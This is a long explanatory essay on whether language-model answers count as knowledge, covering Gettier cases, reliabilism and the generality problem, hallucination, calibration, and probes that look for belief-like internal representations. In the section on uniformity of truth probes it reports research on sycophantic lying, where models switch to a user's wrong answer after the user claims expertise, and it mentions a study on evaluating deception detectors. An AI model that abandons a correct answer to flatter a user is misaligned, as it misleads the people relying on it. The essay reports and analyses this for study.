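# When a language model's answer counts as knowledge: reliability, safety, evidence and calibration

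## What knowing requires and how a model produces an answer

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies knowledge, especially what separates knowing something from merely being right about it. A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of human writing to produce text. ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek all run on such models, and people ask them factual questions every day. Many of the answers are true, but some are false, and the false ones often have the same even tone as the true ones. This is why epistemologists as well as engineers now ask whether the true answers amount to knowledge.

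In May 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025). They asked it to give a date only if it knew it. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in the autumn.

Nobody would say the model knew the date. If a fourth attempt had produced the right one, it would have looked just like the other three and come about in the same way, so it is hard to see how it could count as knowledge either. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, a later version of the work in the journal *Nature*, observe that models seldom err on dates that many texts repeat, such as Albert Einstein's birthday. Yet a correct "14 March"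 for Einstein has the same form as a wrong "15 June" for Kalai, and the same program writes both. Whether the wrong answer about Kalai counts against the right answer about Einstein depends on what knowing requires.

### Truth, belief and justification

This report is about propositional knowledge, which is knowing that something is the case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001, last substantively revised in January 2026) distinguishes it from acquaintance, such as knowing Vancouver. Knowing when someone's birthday is also counts as propositional knowledge, because it means knowing the proposition that answers the question.

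Most epistemologists agree that only truths can be known. Nobody can know that 84 is prime, however sure they feel, because it isn't. Allan Hazlett disagrees, citing how people ordinarily talk. Spectators at a lopsided match may say afterwards that they "knew" the home team would lose, although it came back and won. The usual reply is that they were exaggerating. A claim can be true even if nobody can check it, so a model's answer to an obscure question can be true when nobody can confirm it, just as a coin can land heads when nobody looks.

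The theories of knowledge that follow differ in many ways, but all of them keep the truth condition. Timothy Williamson keeps it even though he thinks it was a mistake to try to analyse knowledge into simpler parts. So do the philosophers who recognise a "lightweight" sense of "knowledge" that requires only true belief. In John Hawthorne's example, a teacher who wonders how many students know that Vienna is the capital of Austria simply counts those who answer "Vienna". Most tests of language models are scored the same way. A false answer doesn't meet even this standard, so "15 June" is not knowledge on any of these accounts.

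Knowledge requires more than truth, but what else it requires is harder to say. Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, set out the definition that later writers treat as traditional: a person knows a proposition exactly when it is true, the person believes it, and the person has justification for believing it. The label "traditional" is partly inaccurate, since it was mostly the definition's critics who spelled it out. The justification condition excludes lucky guesses. Someone who is convinced for no reason that a coin will land tails, and turns out to be right, did not know it. A belief can be justified even if the person has never argued for it. Most people could not say how they would justify the belief that five plus five equals ten, yet they know it. So a model's inability to defend a correct answer would not by itself show that it lacks knowledge.

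Gettier argued in a three-page paper that the definition is too broad. He assumed that a person can be justified in believing something false, and that this justification carries over to whatever the person correctly deduces from that belief. In one of his two cases, Smith and Jones have applied for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has just counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith therefore believes that Jones will get the job and that Jones has ten coins in his pocket, and he deduces that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. Unknown to Smith, he will get the job himself, and he also has ten coins in his pocket. The deduced belief is true and justified, but it is true because of the coins in Smith's own pocket, and he based it on the coins in Jones's.

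The Indian philosopher Dharmottara described such a case around 770, long before Gettier. In it, thirsty travellers mistake a mirage for water and then find real water under a rock at the same spot. In 1994 Linda Zagzebski in effect gave a general method for constructing more cases, which starts with a justified false belief and changes the story so that luck makes the belief true.

The recipe also works for language models. Suppose a user asks a model with web search for the birth month of a chemist called Anna Weller. The search returns an entry from a reference work that is almost always accurate, but its editors have confused the chemist with a painter of the same name and printed the painter's birthday, 12 March. The model writes "Weller's birthday is 12 March" as an intermediate step and answers "March". If the chemist's real birthday is in October, the answer is well supported but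 false. If it is 30 March, the answer is true, and a grader who checks only the final answer will mark it correct, but the answer still depends on the false claim that the chemist's birthday is 12 March, which is the painter's.

An early repair added the condition that knowledge must not be inferred from a falsehood. That handles Smith's coins and Weller's birthday, but a belief can also be true by luck without any inference. Someone who sees a perfect robot dog in a field and believes a dog is there may be right only because a real dog is lying out of sight a few feet away. A model that guesses a birthday with no intermediate step will also sometimes be right, about once in 365 tries if it has no relevant information. More generally, Zagzebski's recipe produces a counterexample to any added condition that a false belief could also meet.

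Much later work therefore tries to specify what kind of luck is incompatible with knowledge. Reliabilists require that a belief come from a process that tends to produce true ones. Defenders of a safety condition require that a belief formed in that way could not easily have been false, which Duncan Pritchard prefers to frame in terms of risk. Evidentialists such as Earl Conee and Richard Feldman ask whether the believer's evidence supports the proposition. These conditions can give different verdicts on the same answer. Weller's "March" came from a reliable reference work, and the entry was good evidence, so the answer seems to meet both the reliability and evidence conditions. It is less likely to meet the safety condition, because two people who share a name seldom share a birth month, so the answer could easily have been false.

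### How the answer comes about

To apply any of these conditions to a model, one needs to know how it arrives at an answer. A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, including the user's question, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The probability of a whole answer is the product of these steps:

p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

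Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. To write an answer, the system chooses a token, adds it to the text and computes the probabilities for the next one.

The choice is usually a weighted random draw, known as sampling. Suppose a model gives no possible birthday for Kalai more than a 4% probability. Three draws will probably give three different dates. If the same model puts 98% on 14 March for Einstein, three draws will almost always agree. The program runs the same way both times, and only the spread of probabilities differs.

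Processing text as tokens also explains some odd errors. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK". In ten trials it answered 2 or 3, although there is only one. The model receives the word as tokens, which don't directly show the individual letters.

The probabilities come from training, which begins with pretraining. In this stage, developers adjust the model to make the average of −log p(x) as small as possible over an enormous collection of texts x, which means raising the probability of things people have written. A passage given a probability of one half contributes about 0.7 to this average before dividing by the number of texts, and a passage given one in a hundred contributes about 4.6. The calculation doesn't take into account whether the passage is true. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training texts carry no labels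 marking statements as true or false. Pretraining still tends to favor true statements about subjects like Einstein's birthday or the capital of Austria, because people who write about them mostly agree and are mostly right. When a fact appears once or never in the training texts, the model has little information about it, which is one reason models guess.

Developers then train the model further, often on feedback. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people judge the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more probable. Kalai and colleagues cite work in which this and similar methods reduced the repetition of conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. But human feedback cannot reliably favor a correct date over a wrong one when the people judging cannot tell which is correct.

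Many recent systems do more before they answer. Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, a law firm's summary of that report, describes "reasoning" models as generating and comparing several possible outcomes before choosing a final answer. In practice the model writes out intermediate text, and this text becomes part of what the next token depends on. A web search adds to the same running text, except that the words come from pages other people wrote. Both can make a true answer much more likely. They also create the opening for the Weller case, in which a false sentence enters the text early and a true answer comes out at the end. (The written steps may not show everything that shaped the answer, so a false step on the page does not prove that the answer depended on it.)

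Extra reasoning does not remove the problem. In November 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three systems what "PGGB" stands for. GPT-5 answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude Sonnet 4.5 named an investment fund, and DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode on, answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none declined to answer or asked for context. Newer models have since replaced these, and Kalai and colleagues report in the same article that rates of such errors have fallen substantially since the early systems.

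### Hallucination and confidence

Answers like these are usually called hallucinations, meaning plausible false statements that a model presents as fact. OpenAI's definition is similar, but others are wider. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture that Kalai gave at MIT, counts any false information a model outputs. Some researchers apply the word to text that has no basis in the training data or the prompt. A common division separates intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the user's prompt, as the letter count does, from extrinsic ones, which contradict the training data or the outside world.

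The definition of hallucination matters when asking what a model knows. If a model guessed Kalai's birthday correctly, its answer would be true and so would not be a hallucination on the definition used here, even though the model produced it the same way it produced its wrong answers. The answer could be a hallucination on the definition based on missing grounds. A low hallucination rate in the usual sense therefore does not show how many of a model's true answers were guesses.

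"Confident" is just as ambiguous. Sometimes it describes only the wording, as when a model gives a date without expressing doubt. Researchers who want to measure confidence use a number from 0 to 1 for how likely the answer is to be right. They can calculate it from the model's token probabilities, but these are probabilities of particular strings of words. If a model is equally likely to write "14 March" and "March 14", the probability is split between them, so the figure for either one understates the model's confidence in the date. Researchers can also ask the same question many times and measure how often the answers agree, or ask the model to state a percentage, which is itself generated text.

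These readings give different results for DeepSeek-V3's birthday answers. Each reply was worded confidently, but together the replies did not show confidence, since three attempts gave three different dates. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* calls arbitrary, shifting answers of this kind confabulation and interprets the inconsistency as a sign that no stable belief lies behind them. A user who asks only once sees one date and cannot tell that the answers vary.

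### The model, the answer and the user

Saying that a language model "knows" something can refer to a state inside the model, the answer it gives, or the belief a user forms from that answer. Writers do not always say which they mean. In *Defining Knowledge*, Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024) reviewed the standard philosophical definitions of knowledge, worked out versions that could apply to language models, and found inconsistencies and gaps in how language technology researchers use the word.

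Mugleston, Truong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Epistemology in the Age of Large Language Models* that the compressed internal representations a model forms in training are best described as knowledge. *The Epistemological AI Turn* (2026) is more guarded, saying that "we simply do not yet know" whether the word applies to models in any sense. Part of the difficulty is that the traditional definition of knowledge requires belief, and whether a model has beliefs depends on what beliefs are. Millière (2026) traces disputes about representation and attitudes in these systems to much older disagreements about language and the mind.

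An answer is easier to examine, because it is a piece of text that is true or false and was produced by a particular process. A sentence has no beliefs, so calling an answer knowledge is shorthand. It means that the answer was produced in a way that would give knowledge to a believer who reached the same proposition that way. This use fits fairly well with Edward Craig's view that people need the concept of knowledge to pick out reliable informants, since anyone deciding whether to act on a chatbot's reply has the same need.

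The user's belief must meet its own conditions to count as knowledge. Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) mentions lawyers who were fined $5,000 for submitting legal research that contained invented cases. The lawyers believed the cases were real, but that belief was false, so it could not be knowledge. If the model had given them a real citation and they had checked it in the court's records, they would have known that the case existed, even if the model had only guessed it. DuVall (2026), in *The Epistemic of Language Models*, considers users who check nothing, and asks whether people can gain testimonial knowledge, the kind that comes from taking another's word, from a language model.

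In Bertrand Russell's example, someone who looks at a stopped clock at the moment it happens to be right gains a true belief about the time, but not knowledge. A working clock does give its reader knowledge, though nobody thinks the clock itself knows the time. Similarly, a model could be a reliable source for Einstein's birthday but right only by luck about Kalai's, whether or not it has any beliefs.

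## Whether a model can believe what it says

On most theories of knowledge, knowing something requires believing it. If language models have no beliefs, then on these theories they know nothing, however accurate their answers are. Belief in this sense does not require a feeling of conviction. Most people believe that Napoleon never used a telephone, though the thought has probably never crossed their minds. So even if a model has no feelings, that does not show that it has no beliefs.

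### What the definitions ask of a model

One of the five definitions of knowledge that Fierro and colleagues adapted for language models comes from Crispin Sartwell, who holds that knowledge is simply true belief. Sartwell also holds that a belief has to belong to a system of beliefs. The version for models therefore requires a model's beliefs to be consistent and closed under implication, which means the model must believe whatever follows from its beliefs and nothing that contradicts them.

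Suppose a model answers that Einstein was born on 14 March 1879. Consistency requires that it not also accept, when asked a different question, that he was born in 1880. Closure requires it to accept that he was 20 on New Year's Day 1900. A model that gave the right birthday but the wrong age would not know the birthday on this definition. Taken literally, closure is too strong a requirement for people as well, since anyone who believed the axioms of arithmetic would have to believe every theorem that follows from them. A practical test can require only fairly obvious consequences, and it is not clear which ones count as obvious.

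The traditional definition, which Fierro and colleagues take from Robert Nozick, also requires that the model be justified in its belief. Linda Zagzebski's requires that the belief arise from intellectual virtue, which for a model means that a concern for truth must have produced it. Under a definition based on J. L. Austin, a model knows a true proposition if the proposition helps it predict other things correctly. Timothy Williamson leaves knowledge unanalysed, though he still thinks that people believe what they know. A model could easily meet one of these definitions and fail another. The one based on Austin requires little more than that a fact help the model get other answers right, but it is hard to see how a program trained to predict text would satisfy Zagzebski's.

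Fierro and colleagues also surveyed about 100 professional philosophers and computer scientists on which definitions of knowledge they preferred and whether models can know anything. Such a survey can show how experts use the word "know", but not whether a particular model has the beliefs that most of the definitions require.

### Mimicry and indifference to truth

Duncan Pritchard denies that models believe anything. Many critics agree, because they think models only imitate the way people talk. In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this criticism with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded islanders. It knows no English, but it learns which messages tend to follow which, well enough to impersonate one of them. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to fight it off with some sticks. The octopus has never connected the words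 "bear" and "stick" with anything, so it can't give useful advice.

One reply is that words can refer to things their user has never encountered. Someone who can't tell an elm from a beech still refers to elms by the word "elm", because other speakers can tell them apart. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) cites Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen as defending models along these lines. If that is right, the word "bear" in a model's sentence can refer to bears, but it doesn't follow that the model believes the sentence.

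Herrmann and Levinstein are more interested in a related argument from Murray Shanahan, that a bare model has no real knowledge because fundamentally it only predicts the next piece of text. They think this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Natural selection favored people for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, but true beliefs about predators and food helped them leave descendants. Similarly, representing which statements are true could help a model predict text well. This shows only that models might have beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open the empirical question of whether they do.

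Some philosophers make a harsher criticism. They apply to ChatGPT the term "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt used for talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true. A liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it, but a student who hasn't done the reading and wants to sound as if he has can ignore it. These philosophers argue that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth whether or not it has intentions. If it has none, it doesn't intend to convey truths. If it does have intentions, they come from its design, and its designers built it to produce convincing text, not accurate text. They add that ChatGPT is indifferent to truth even when its answer is right, because the true sentences come from the same process as the false ones.

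That last step matters most for whether a true answer can be knowledge, and it is the weakest. A thermometer has no aim either, but its reading depends on the temperature. A model's answer of "14 March" for Einstein's birthday likewise depends on what many people wrote, and most of them had it right. A process can therefore be indifferent to the truth, in the sense of having no aim, and still track it quite closely. The design argument has also become less convincing, since developers now train models partly on whether their answers are correct.

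Indifference also doesn't rule out belief. A student bluffing through an essay on a book has many beliefs, including some about the book, but doesn't consult them much. If the charge of indifference is right, it may show only that what a model writes is a poor guide to what it believes.

### Belief as a pattern in behaviour

Functional accounts define a belief by what it does. Believing that it is raining, for example, is being in a state that leads someone who wants to stay dry to take an umbrella. In Daniel Dennett's version, which is the most permissive, a system has a belief to the extent that we can predict its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent with that belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) adopts this approach because deciding whether a model deceives someone requires a view of what it believes.

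The prediction can be tested. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas. The models had to judge whether a patient should have a test for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf was secretly the werewolf, and which of two conditions in a social science experiment would produce the higher result. For each case, Smolin and Wilder asked for three probability estimates and 13 decisions.

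Most of the decisions were the same choice described differently. One prompt told the model to act if the probability was above one third. Another counted missing a real case as twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offered a bet that won two points if the event happened and lost one if it didn't. Anyone trying to do best on average should act in all three when the probability is above one third.

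Smolin and Wilder then assumed that one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, lay behind all 16 responses, and interpreted it as the model's degree of belief. For each yes-or-no decision they used the formula

logit Pr(act) = α + β × logit(z), with β > 0

where logit(x) is the logarithm of the odds, x/(1 − x). Together α and β set how high z must be before the model is more likely than not to act, and β sets how abruptly its behaviour changes there. Because β is positive, a higher degree of belief can only make acting more likely. They estimated z from some of a model's responses and used it to predict the others.

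For the most capable models, the predictions put responses in the right order about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the predictions. Asking one of the best models directly for a probability gave over 90% of the predictive power of all its other responses combined. Weaker models were much less predictable, and they often required a higher z when the decision was presented as a bet.

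This is good evidence that strong models act on something like a single estimate. But the prompts supplied most of the relevant facts, so the experiment tests judgments about a new patient or game more than recall of facts from training, such as a birthday. Smolin and Wilder also accept that a sceptic could grant every result and still deny that z is a belief. Some accounts of belief allow that denial, though Dennett's does not.

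Even if a model has beliefs, they may belong to one conversation and not to the model in general. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability. About half of the variation in the answers came from which piece of reasoning preceded them. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* adds that models readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. If a user addresses a model as a medieval astronomer, it may place the Earth at the centre of the universe in every answer and behave just as an agent who believed it would.

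### Looking for belief inside the model

A rival view holds that a real belief needs an internal structure that represents the proposition, such as a sentence in a language of thought, so good behaviour is not enough. Herrmann and Levinstein don't insist on internal structure for every believer, but they recommend looking for it in models. Researchers can read and alter every number a model computes, but they can't pay it for honest forecasts as they can pay a person.

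Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling an internal representation belief-like, each of which can be met to some degree. It should be accurate on questions where the model ought to have true beliefs. It should be coherent, so that the model doesn't represent both a sentence and its negation as true, or change its verdict when someone rewords the sentence. It should be uniform, working the same way across subjects such as cities and numbers. And the model should use it to work out what to write. Accuracy is one of the standards because true beliefs should help explain why models do so well. It is a test for finding beliefs in general, so a particular belief can still be false.

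Most of the evidence comes from probes. A probe is a small separate program that receives only the model's internal activity while the model processes a sentence, and learns from labelled examples to sort true sentences from false ones. But other properties correlate with truth in any convenient set of examples. A probe that detected whether most Westerners believe a sentence, for instance, would sort many test sentences just as well. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein examined probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell that were over 80% accurate on common facts. When the test included negations, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40 and 60%, even when the probes had trained on some negated sentences.

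Later probes do better, though not everywhere. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported in 2023 that true and false statements differ along a consistent direction in a model's internal activity. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares their results with those of a classifier that sees only the wording. Probes trained on sentences about which of two numbers is larger or smaller correctly judged 97% of Spanish–English translations, compared with 49% for the wording classifier, so wording can hardly explain their accuracy. But when trained only on "larger than" sentences and tested on "smaller than" sentences, the probe was right only 7% of the time in a 13-billion-parameter model and 55% in a 70-billion-parameter one. The wording classifier got every test sentence wrong, presumably because number words that go with a true "larger than" go with a false "smaller than". The smaller model's probe seems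 to have picked up much the same pattern.

A model processes text in successive layers, and results also depend on which layer researchers examine. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained a probe at every layer of several small models. In one model with 32 layers, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" were almost perfect from the fourth layer. Between the fourth and tenth layers, however, they misclassified nearly all negated sentences, and they handled both kinds only in the middle layers. The early signal may reflect an association between Paris and France, regardless of what the sentence asserts about them. Even the later signal was reliable mainly for recalled facts. It became unreliable when judging a sentence required keeping track of intermediate results, such as when counting how many of several cities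 are in Germany.

The evidence on uniformity is also mixed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested probes on five kinds of truth (definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical). A probe trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but mostly failed on what they call sycophantic lying. To collect examples of it, they asked a model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a user who claimed expertise and stated an answer. They kept the cases where the model switched to the user's answer. Probes trained on the ordinary kinds of truth barely beat chance at separating these cases from ones where the model kept its answer. A probe trained on all the kinds together, including sycophantic lying, did well, so a more general signal does exist.

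Some of these switches may not have been lies. It can be reasonable to change your mind about an algebra problem when someone with a doctorate in mathematics disagrees with you, and a model that did so would not be writing something it believed false. That might partly explain why the probes failed. However, probes carried over better between sycophancy and other falsehoods in models that had only been pretrained, which suggests that later training changes how models represent agreeing with a user.

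The hardest standard to establish is use, which requires that the model rely on the information when it answers. Ying and colleagues altered a model's activity along the directions their probes had found and measured how this changed its preference for correct answers over wrong ones on about 1,000 factual questions. Changes along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the odds of the correct answer by around 5% on average, while changes along the general direction lowered them by about 7%. A probe can therefore find information about truth that the model does not use when it answers.

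Sometimes the internal signal and the answer disagree. Poulis and colleagues cite work by Kevin Liu and colleagues in which probes were often a better guide than the model's own output when that output was uncertain. Developers can also train models to predict their own accuracy. If a probe marks an answer as false but the model gives it without any sign of doubt, it is unclear what the model believes. Someone who identifies belief with internal representation might conclude that the model doesn't believe what it wrote. On a functional account, the written answer is part of the behaviour to explain, and the signal is relevant only if it helps predict what the model does next. The experiments so far make it reasonable, at least on a functional account, to attribute beliefs about simple, familiar facts to strong models, but not to assume that every fluent answer expresses a belief.

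### Knowledge without belief

Some philosophers deny that knowing requires believing. In a case from Colin Radford, a man insists that he never learned any English history. Asked when Queen Elizabeth I died, he guesses 1603, and he gets many of the other questions right too. He learned the dates at school but has forgotten learning them. Radford held that the man knows the date even though he doesn't believe it. Others reply that he believes it without realising, or that he doesn't know it because he has no reason to trust his answer. If Radford is right, a model that retained Einstein's birthday from training could know it in the same way. His argument doesn't extend to the dates the model gave for Adam Kalai's birthday, since there was no sign that it had retained anything.

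Another option is to recognise a distinct kind of knowledge that models could have, as L. A. Paul's taxonomy does. Céline Budding makes a detailed case for one candidate in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, arguing that models can have tacit knowledge as Martin Davies defined it. The usual example is grammar. Fluent speakers follow rules they could not state, and a linguist explains their speech by supposing that something in them embodies those rules. Davies required "causal systematicity", which means roughly that when several performances follow the same pattern, a common internal cause must produce them. A parrot that had memorised each sentence separately would not meet this requirement. Davies thought neural networks would not meet it either, but Budding argues that language models can because of features of their design. Tacit knowledge of this kind explains what a system can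 do, but it differs from knowing that a particular answer is true. A model could have it and still be guessing when it gives someone's birthday.

Even if models have no beliefs of any kind, the other conditions on knowledge can still be applied to their answers. One can ask how often the process behind an answer produces true ones, whether it could easily have produced a false one, and what information supported the answer. The same questions apply to the belief that a user forms on reading it. Jennifer Lackey describes a teacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but teaches it accurately because the job requires it. The teacher does not believe that humans descend from earlier species, and so on most theories does not know it. Lackey argues that the pupils can still come to know it from the lessons, because what the teacher tells them is reliable.

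## Process reliability, and which process to count

Lackey's argument about the pupils appeals to reliability, which process reliabilism makes the basis of justification. The standard version of the theory comes from the philosopher Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979). Goldman wanted to explain why people count some beliefs as justified and others as unjustified, without using evaluative terms such as "good grounds". Wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often lead to false beliefs, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true ones. He concluded that a belief is justified when a reliable process causes it. Someone who gets a good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards is better justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it from far away, because distant glimpses lead to more mistakes.

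### Inputs, outputs and the truth ratio

By a process, Goldman means a procedure that turns inputs into beliefs. The inputs might be signals from the eyes, earlier beliefs, or even hopes and fears. One episode of looking at a goat happens once and produces a belief that is either true or false. Only a type of process, such as looking at nearby animals in daylight, can produce true beliefs 80% of the time. That percentage is its truth ratio:

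truth ratio = true beliefs produced ÷ all beliefs produced

A process is reliable if a high enough proportion of its outputs are true. We can apply this to a language model without settling whether it has beliefs by treating questions as the inputs and answers as the outputs.

Reasoning and memory take beliefs as inputs, so they need separate treatment. Someone who reasons perfectly from false premises will reach many false conclusions, but the reasoning isn't at fault. Goldman therefore requires these processes to be only conditionally reliable, meaning that their outputs are mostly true when their inputs are true. The input beliefs must also be justified. Justification thus depends on a belief's whole history, so a person who once had excellent evidence for a date can still be justified in believing that date after forgetting the evidence.

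In the case of the chemist Anna Weller, the date "12 March" came from a reliable reference work, although the entry gave the wrong person's birthday. The step from "12 March" to "March" is conditionally reliable because it never turns a truth into a falsehood. On Goldman's theory, "March" is therefore justified. Even if the month happens to be right, Goldman need not call the answer knowledge, since he accepts that a justified true belief may fail a further requirement of the kind philosophers proposed after Gettier.

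Long chains of reasoning raise another difficulty, which Goldman mentions in a note. Suppose a model writes ten steps, each of which is right 95% of the time if the previous ones were right, and one wrong step spoils the answer. The answer will be right only about 60% of the time, since 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. Yet every step might count as reliable, and under the theory, the conclusion would then be justified. Goldman replies that he is describing the ordinary idea of justification, which people formed without thinking about such chains, and that a stricter theory could rule them out.

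### Why there is no agreed threshold

Goldman doesn't say how high the truth ratio must be, only that it needn't be 100%, so a justified belief can be false. He thinks the ordinary idea of justification is vague on this point, and that a theory of it should be equally vague. He also leaves open whether the ratio covers only the beliefs a process actually produces or also those it would produce in other realistic situations. For a language model, the two ratios could differ a good deal, because nobody has asked it most of the questions it could answer.

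A reliable process should at least produce more true beliefs than false ones. Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, accept this but think many uses require much greater reliability. They draw on a well-known example in which you plan to pay in a cheque on Friday, see a long queue, and remember that the bank opens on Saturdays. If missing the deadline would cost you a small fine, it seems natural to say you know the bank will be open tomorrow. If missing it would be disastrous, it seems you ought to check first, and many people become reluctant to say that you know.

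Some philosophers conclude that the threshold for knowledge rises with the stakes. A model that is right 95% of the time about drug doses might then give knowledge to a student revising for an exam but not to a nurse about to give an injection. Others hold that the nurse and the student know the same things, but that the nurse has more reason to double-check. Until this dispute is settled, no single percentage will satisfy everyone. One could avoid a cut-off by asking whether the degree of confidence in a belief matches the proportion of such beliefs that are true, but that changes the question from whether a belief is justified to how confident someone should be.

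### The generality problem

Even if we agreed on a threshold, we would still have to decide which process to measure. In *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, Conee and Feldman (1998) describe a woman called Smith who sees a maple tree through a window. Her belief that it is a maple comes from a visual process, from a process of judging trees by leaf shape, and, because the window is solid, from a process of identifying trees behind a solid obstruction. These types of process have very different truth ratios. Goldman himself had noticed this problem in 1979 but had no precise solution.

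The same thing happens with a model's answers. Suppose a user asks for a minor composer's birthday, and the model answers "9 May" with high confidence. Suppose someone has also checked 10,000 of the model's answers and sorted them in three ways. All the figures here are invented.

| Type of process | Answers checked | Right | Truth ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| This model's answers | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
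| Its answers about minor figures' birthdays | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Its answers given with high confidence | 6,000 | 5,880 | 98% |

The answer "9 May" belongs to every row. With a threshold of 80%, it is justified as one of the model's answers and as a high-confidence answer, but not as an answer about a minor figure's birthday. With a threshold of 95%, it is justified only as a high-confidence answer.

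The most relevant type is surely high-confidence answers about minor figures' birthdays, but the table doesn't determine the truth ratio for this combination of rows. Suppose 50 of the 200 birthday answers had high confidence. All 50 could be right, with 70 right answers and 80 wrong ones among the other 150. All 50 could also be wrong, because the high-confidence row contains 120 errors. The ratio could be anything from 0 to 100%, so someone would have to measure it separately.

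Conee and Feldman require a solution to pick types by a general rule rather than case by case, to give plausible verdicts, and to keep the idea that reliability is what justifies a belief. They compare a theory without a rule to saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, and then looking at the winner to decide which type was suitable. Without a rule, someone who already suspects that "9 May" was a guess can choose the 60% row and someone who trusts the model can choose the 98% row, but neither choice explains anything.

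### Attempts to pick out the right type

Everyday categories such as "remembering" or "guessing" made Goldman's theory attractive, but they are too broad. Conee and Feldman point out that a quick glance can justify the belief that there is a tree in the garden but not a belief about how many leaves it has. For a model, "recalling something from training" is just as broad, since it covers both Einstein's birthday and a composer's.

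James Beebe proposed much narrower types. On his view, two beliefs come from the same type of process only if they match in every factor that affects the chance of being right. For the composer, these factors might include how many texts mention the date and whether those texts agree. It is hard to say where the narrowing should stop, because, as Lyons notes in *Algorithm and Parameters*, whether a belief is true is itself a factor that affects its chance of being true. He credits Julien Dutant and Erik Olsson with showing that on Beebe's theory a belief is justified if and only if it is true. "9 May" would then be perfectly justified if the composer was born that day, even if the model had picked the date at random.

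A reliabilist could define the process type using only factors that someone can check without knowing the right answer. This restriction is sensible for predicting whether an answer is right, but it would make the type depend on which factors people have thought of checking. A new discovery about the model could then change whether last year's answers were justified.

Another suggestion, which Goldman made in 1986, is to choose the narrowest type that caused the belief. Conee and Feldman object that such a type would have only one possible output, so any belief in a necessary truth would come from a perfectly reliable process. A model that reached "17 × 24 = 408" through mistakes that happened to cancel out would be as well justified as one that multiplied correctly. In their own example, a man counts the notches on an elm leaf, divides by six, gets his "magic number" for elms and concludes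 that the tree is an elm. If only elm leaves have that pattern of notches, his nonsensical method is perfectly reliable on this definition.

Lyons makes a more promising proposal, which is to start from the processes psychology already distinguishes and classify them by algorithm, the step-by-step procedure that leads from input to output. Looking up 7 × 8 in a memorised table is a different algorithm from adding seven eight times, though both give 56. A difference in subject matter alone doesn't make a different algorithm. For example, recognising cats and recognising dogs count as one process if no brain damage could remove one ability without the other. Lyons then divides processes further by what he calls parameters, general conditions that affect processing in a lawlike way, such as attention, lighting, or the strength of a feeling of knowing.

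This theory would probably reject "answers about minor figures' birthdays" as a type, because birthdays are just a subject. It would separate recalling a date from working it out in written steps or copying it from a web page, if different mechanisms in the model do these things. Confidence could be a parameter, much like a person's feeling of knowing, if it affects how the model processes questions in general. The most relevant ratio for "9 May" might then be the one for high-confidence recall. But Lyons designed the theory for human minds and relies on psychology to supply the algorithms and laws. Researchers would need a comparable science of language models before they could say with confidence what the theory implies here. Even then, the average for high-confidence recall could hide a subject on which the model is usually wrong.

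Mark Heller suggested that context determines which process counts. Someone who has just listed three ways of starting an old car can say "that way is reliable" and be understood. Similarly, a user comparing chatbots might care about all of a model's answers, while a biographer might care about its answers about birthdays. Conee and Feldman reply that most conversations about knowledge don't single out any process, and that speakers can be mistaken about which one was involved. Jones may think Smith identified a bird from a brief glimpse when Smith recognised its song. A user can likewise assume that a date came from a model's training when the model had looked it up.

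Conee and Feldman called the prospects for a solution to the generality problem "worse than bleak" and concluded that process reliabilism fails. Michael Bishop argues that some version of the problem affects every plausible theory of justification, because anyone who defends a belief by saying they formed it reliably has to explain why that description of their method matters rather than another. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disagrees, treating the problem as specific to process reliabilism and a few closely related views. Bishop's argument has some force for language models, though. A user who reasons "this model is right 90% of the time, so this answer is probably right" has to choose a type of process, whatever theory of justification they hold.

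### Reliable with no reason to think so

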